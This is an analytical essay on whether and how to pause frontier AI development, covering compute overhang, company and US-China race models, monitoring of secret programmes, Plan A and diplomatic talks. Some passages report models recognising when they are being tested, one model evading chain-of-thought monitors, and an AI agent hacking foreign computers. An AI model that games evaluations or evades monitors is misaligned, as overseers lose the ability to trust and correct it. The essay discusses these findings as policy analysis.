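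AI may speed up safety research as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and improved it. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

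If agents like these come to do most safety research, the compute available to them may matter more than the number of months a pause adds. But the agents succeeded on faults that a public test can score. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence would turn against people, so an automated researcher could make mistakes on that problem without anyone noticing.

Interpretability could also improve suddenly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that people can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in large language models. In a preliminary check of one model, about 90 percent of the neuron responses examined had one main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but thinks some of the excitement was excessive, because knowing what each part does is still much less than knowing what the whole model will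 do.

Results from released models are less encouraging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* concludes that unchanged scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores are still some evidence of how a model will behave.

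The hardest question is whether this progress will help with much stronger models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thought most current models were fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. According to the essay *Returning to ARC*, even optimists expect methods for preventing malicious behaviour to fail once people can't recognise such behaviour even when someone points it out. Several methods could fail at the same time, possibly before AI is broadly superhuman.

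The alignment results of 2026 can reassure Ben a good deal, because he fears careless companies and the results show what careful ones can achieve. Ana fears that present methods will stop working at some level of AI capability. More evidence that they work below that level would reassure her only slightly, and she might expect a year's pause to achieve almost nothing.

### Chips and algorithms that pile up during a pause

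Even productive research during a pause might not help if unused chips piled up (a "compute overhang") and made the restart too abrupt. In Gan's model, a year's pause leaves a company with four times the compute, which doubles the speed of its research. By his formula, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months then lasts about 11, so a twelve-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months.

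This build-up could make a pause reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. If the pause comes at the start, the company spends longer with its weakest model and less time with each of the dangerous ones. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability instead. The example assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed, which people who worry about an abrupt restart deny. If haste makes each advance more dangerous, the build-up could raise the total risk.

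Supporters of a pause have better replies. A regulator could control the restart by limiting how much compute goes to capability research. Learning first does this and gives most of the extra compute to safety, which turns the build-up into an advantage. An agreement could also restrict chip production, as Karnofsky would have liked. In a long pause, companies that couldn't use new chips would eventually buy fewer. That wouldn't help much in a short pause. Anthropic, for example, says it buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well in advance.

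Better algorithms are harder to control than chips, because anyone who knows an algorithm can use it. If researchers kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year while the supply of chips grew fourfold, developers would end a year's pause with the equivalent of twelve times as much compute as they had at the start. A pause that stopped only large training runs would therefore allow a larger jump in capability when it ended than one that also stopped capability research.

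The build-up of unused compute is most dangerous when a pause collapses. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. In an orderly restart, regulators can bring the spare chips into use gradually, but only if they keep their powers after the pause ends.

### Whether faster development could be safer

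The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make a more general argument for speed, which Gan draws on in both papers. If existing technology already threatens humanity, staying at that level of technology is dangerous, and faster development can lower the total risk by shortening the time people spend there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year until it has the technology to remove the danger. The total risk is about 18 percent if that takes 100 years and about 9.5 percent if it takes 50. Each new technology may bring a danger of its own, but if that danger doesn't depend on how fast the technology is developed, slowing down doesn't reduce it and only adds years of exposure to the yearly risk.

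For AI, this argument is strongest against a pause that achieves nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as moving in one direction and ask how fast it should go. But a company can also change what it develops by moving compute from capability research to safety research. When safety research is productive enough, the protection it adds outweighs the extra exposure to risk.

Their argument also depends on development eventually reaching a safer state. In the main case, Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that beats top experts and is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues after that, faster development is less attractive, because people would start living with the most dangerous models earlier and with less safety knowledge.

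## Whether restraint can hold against rivals

A pause gives safety researchers more time, but it also gives rivals time to catch up. Many company leaders and government advisers who think the risk is high therefore oppose stopping alone. The strength of their objection depends on how long their lead would last and whether the rivals could agree to stop together.

### Competition between companies

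In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines three equally capable companies going through the takeoff period at the same time. Each chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three.

Gan asks how much a month's delay must lower the total hazard before a company will accept it. If one owner ran all three companies, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough to offset receiving the profits a month later. A separate company counts only its own losses from a catastrophe, a third of the total, so it needs a cut three times as large. It also risks a rival arriving first and winning the market. In the model, a company that arrives a year before both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if they all arrive together. When this risk is included, the company accepts a month's delay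 only for a cut about 33 times as large as the single owner would need.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company nearly stops, two race | 0.06% and 35% | About 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
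| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan adjusted the value of arriving first until the companies chose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't prove that commercial rivalry drives the race, but it shows how much a common rule could achieve if rivalry does.

When one company nearly stops, the risk falls by 18 percentage points. About 14 of those points follow from the assumption that each company accounts for a third of the danger, and only about 4 come from its rivals slowing down in response. If most of the danger comes from whoever first builds a model of a certain strength, one company's stopping would reduce the risk much less.

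Under the model, companies have no such excuse for opposing a rule that binds everyone. Gan's common rule is the one that best serves the companies' commercial interests, with no weight given to anyone else's life. If racing carries a 75 percent risk, his formulas put each company's expected value about 3.3 times as high under the rule as in the race, mainly because the company would probably survive. If the risk is 25 percent, the rule raises that value by only about a fifth. A company that believes the risk is very high should therefore want a binding rule even for selfish reasons.

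A voluntary promise would not hold in the model, because each company would gain by breaking it. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. If its audits led every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the companies would move all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety spending would lower the risk to 4 percent.

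Competition law is the other obstacle to a voluntary slowdown, though it may leave some room for one. Under American guidance, officials judge some research ventures and joint technical standards by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks the law can distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because companies that agree to delay better models are also agreeing on what customers can buy. Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A law that set the pace would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with competitors.

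### How long one country could pause alone

The United States could pause for longer before its rivals caught up than any single American company could. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at only four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The difference comes from copying. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use methods that American researchers discovered, and they would have less and less to copy as they approached a leader that had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock*, another paper by Gan (2026), gives a formula for this. As a simple example, suppose the leader is six steps ahead and both countries advance one step a month, with 0.8 of the follower's monthly step coming from copying and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower closes the first three steps in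 just under four months. By then copying adds only 0.4 of a step a month, and the last three steps take more than eight months. The follower therefore needs about twelve months to close a six-month gap.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan infers a share of about 80 percent from the project's own estimates, so his formula explains the extra months but doesn't confirm them.

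Better security could lengthen the lead. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of copying keeps a halted leader ahead for about 15 months instead of 12. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies can't yet keep a determined foreign government out of their systems, so China might steal the strongest models soon after they are built. If the United States slowed down and used the time to improve its security, it might end up further ahead.

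Gan also simulates the United States pausing for the full twelve months to do safety research while China races. The pause lowers the probability that either country causes a catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, but the United States has no lead left when it restarts. This reduction assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff can prevent a catastrophe in the other. Without that assumption, the pause lowers the probability only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

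Some domestic rules could make matters worse. The AI Futures Project would ideally cap each company's monthly risk, but in Gan's simulation such a cap raises the worldwide probability from 80 percent to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, and lets an unregulated rival catch up. A lag on the models that companies use for research raises the probability to 87 percent. Fixed shares of compute, with 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, spread the delay more evenly and lower the probability to 41 percent. The project says the United States could relax its cap if China sped up, but Gan's simulation leaves out this adjustment.

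Fear of China is therefore a good reason not to stop alone for several years. If the project's estimates are roughly right, it is a weak reason not to stop for a few months. It is no reason to refuse to offer China a joint pause.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

A joint pause could last longer, because neither country would lose ground by keeping it. But each would be tempted to cheat. Gan divides the problem into four steps:

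1. The leading country proposes a joint pause with a certain amount of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring.
3. Each then decides whether to keep the pause or secretly go on developing AI.
4. If monitors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both race. If they don't, the cheat gets ahead.

Gan values a race at 1 for each country and a pause that both keep at 2.5. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and a country that waits while the other cheats gets 0.6. Compared with keeping the pause, cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if monitors discover it in time, so it stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent.

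If the follower starts a secret programme during the pause, monitors have until it catches up with the paused leader to respond. They have twelve months if the programme begins when the pause does. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that begins later takes less time to catch up. The response window shrinks to 8.6 months if the programme begins a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it begins after two years, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

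When monitors have less time to find a secret programme, they must search harder to have the same chance of finding it, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring reaches that limit about 19 months into the pause, when the window for detection has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than keep paying for monitoring.

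| Change to the main example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do equal safety research, with inspectors checking it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 months |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
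| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | It fails from the start |

Joint safety research makes the pause more valuable, so each country has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. Cheaper monitoring helps more than joint research in this example, which is a further reason to develop chip registries and inspection methods before anyone needs them. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could also begin between countries with equal compute.

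Gan chose the values and the price of monitoring for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The result also depends on how success is defined. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it in a war.

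The example is too optimistic in another respect. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that calculates as Gan assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Under Gan's formula, cutting its chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for. Governments that feared an irrational or reckless rival would probably want that extra protection.

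### Plan A

The best-known plan for a joint pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It details a scenario, called Plan A, in which governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how it would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. By the project's estimate, they could find 98.5 percent of all chips.

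*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on a deal between these two countries, but that deal would stop frontier training at once. Under Plan A, companies keep training up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. The pause begins only in 2035, when models match top human experts. For five years, huge numbers of these models work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and other AI models monitor them. Companies also publish all their AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

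The project opposes a much longer pause because it expects the deal to collapse eventually, as several arms-control treaties have. It also calculates that a country hiding the remaining 1.5 percent of chips could build a superintelligence in a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, ever smaller hidden sites become dangerous.

Even a five-year pause would last about three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example, and nearly twice as long as it does with cheaper monitoring. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in those five years. Plan A gives the two governments control of chip production, so they could slow this growth, but the scenario also depends on rapidly growing compute to make everyone rich.

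Plan A would also bring the two countries level. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects China, which is behind, to welcome an enforced tie. But a tie would leave less time to respond to cheating. If two equal countries paused and a twelve-month lead was decisive, cooperation in Gan's model would last about 12 months instead of 19. If a six-month lead was decisive, cooperation could not begin.

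The project can reasonably reply that Gan assumes a cheating country can use its normal research programme, whereas under Plan A a secret programme would have only the hidden chips. In his model, a country with 1.5 percent of its compute would do its own research at about an eighth of the usual speed. So Plan A could hold off secret cheating for much longer than 19 months. It offers less protection against a country that openly expels the inspectors and uses all its chips.

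Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the compute overhang after such a collapse matters most to people with a low estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is 99 percent likely has little to lose from a faster race. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects slow progress without a deal, a failed Plan A could be much worse than no plan. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither country could expect to keep its chips if the deal broke down. That would be a strong deterrent if both countries believed in it, but it would also give each a way to wreck the other's economy, which by then would depend on those chips.

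### Why both sides have to believe in the danger

People who think a joint pause is impossible usually argue that every country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that this stops being true once countries think losing control of AI would be bad enough.

In the model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which means a loss of C for each country. A country that pauses can still win later, and any such win is safe.

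The following example uses their formulas. Suppose two countries are equally matched and there is moderate uncertainty about what superintelligence will require. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 68 percent. Racing is then worth 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C is above about 0.76. The outcome depends on how large both countries think C is:

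- Below 0.76, both race.
- Between 0.76 and about 2.2, each prefers to pause if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race.
- Above 2.2, each pauses even if the other races.

In the middle range, the countries need mutual trust more than they need punishments for cheating. An agreement with inspections could supply it.

When one country is ahead, the follower is harder to persuade to pause than the leader. Suppose the leader would win three times in four if both behaved alike. It should then pause, whatever its rival does, if it thinks C is above about 0.6. The follower should pause only if it thinks C is above about 1.6, because racing is its best chance of overtaking.

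Almost any government would presumably regard extinction as more than 2.2 times as bad as a victory is good, so a pause looks easy if both governments accept the 15 percent risk. If a government thought the risk was only 1 percent and that racing would still improve its chances just as much, it would pause alongside an equal rival only if C were above about 25, and pause while the rival raced only if C were above about 54. Someone who counts future generations might think extinction is that bad, but a government worried about losing a war might not.

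Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the AI safety summits and the new government safety institutes. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Most of their evidence concerns American and British opinion, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe.

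The outcome of Gan's game also depends on the size of the risk. His main example uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario. When he adapts the game to a 25 percent risk at full speed, cooperation ends almost immediately, because the countries gain too little from a pause to justify the monitoring. At 75 percent, the leader fears a race so much that it would rather be overtaken than restart, and the follower can therefore cheat without fear of a response. An agreement then works only from about month 6, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until about month 10.

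This difficulty arises at very high risk because the follower is still tempted to cheat. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a follower that shared the leader's fear and cared enough about survival would not want to cheat. One country's alarm is therefore not enough for a stable pause and could even make that country easier to exploit.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 the US and Chinese governments were far from agreeing about the danger of runaway AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended a meeting in Switzerland where Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about it as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so,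 that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

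Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement. However, the governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on AI and to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. They set the next round of talks for November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

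The United States and China plan to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be that an AI agent had broken into computers in the other country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. Companies will need to report faster for this to work, since Google did not disclose break-ins from May until September 2026.

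An incident channel would not show either country whether the other was keeping to a pause, so it can't replace the monitoring in Gan's model. It could still keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than September's results. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

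The talks may be more useful for showing each government what the other fears. In July, Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but he also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold China back. American export controls make that suspicion understandable, and the United States would answer it better by offering to accept the same inspections as China than by repeating warnings about extinction.

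There are some signs that Chinese researchers take the danger more seriously than the delegates did in 2024. The column cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any model they released in the past year.
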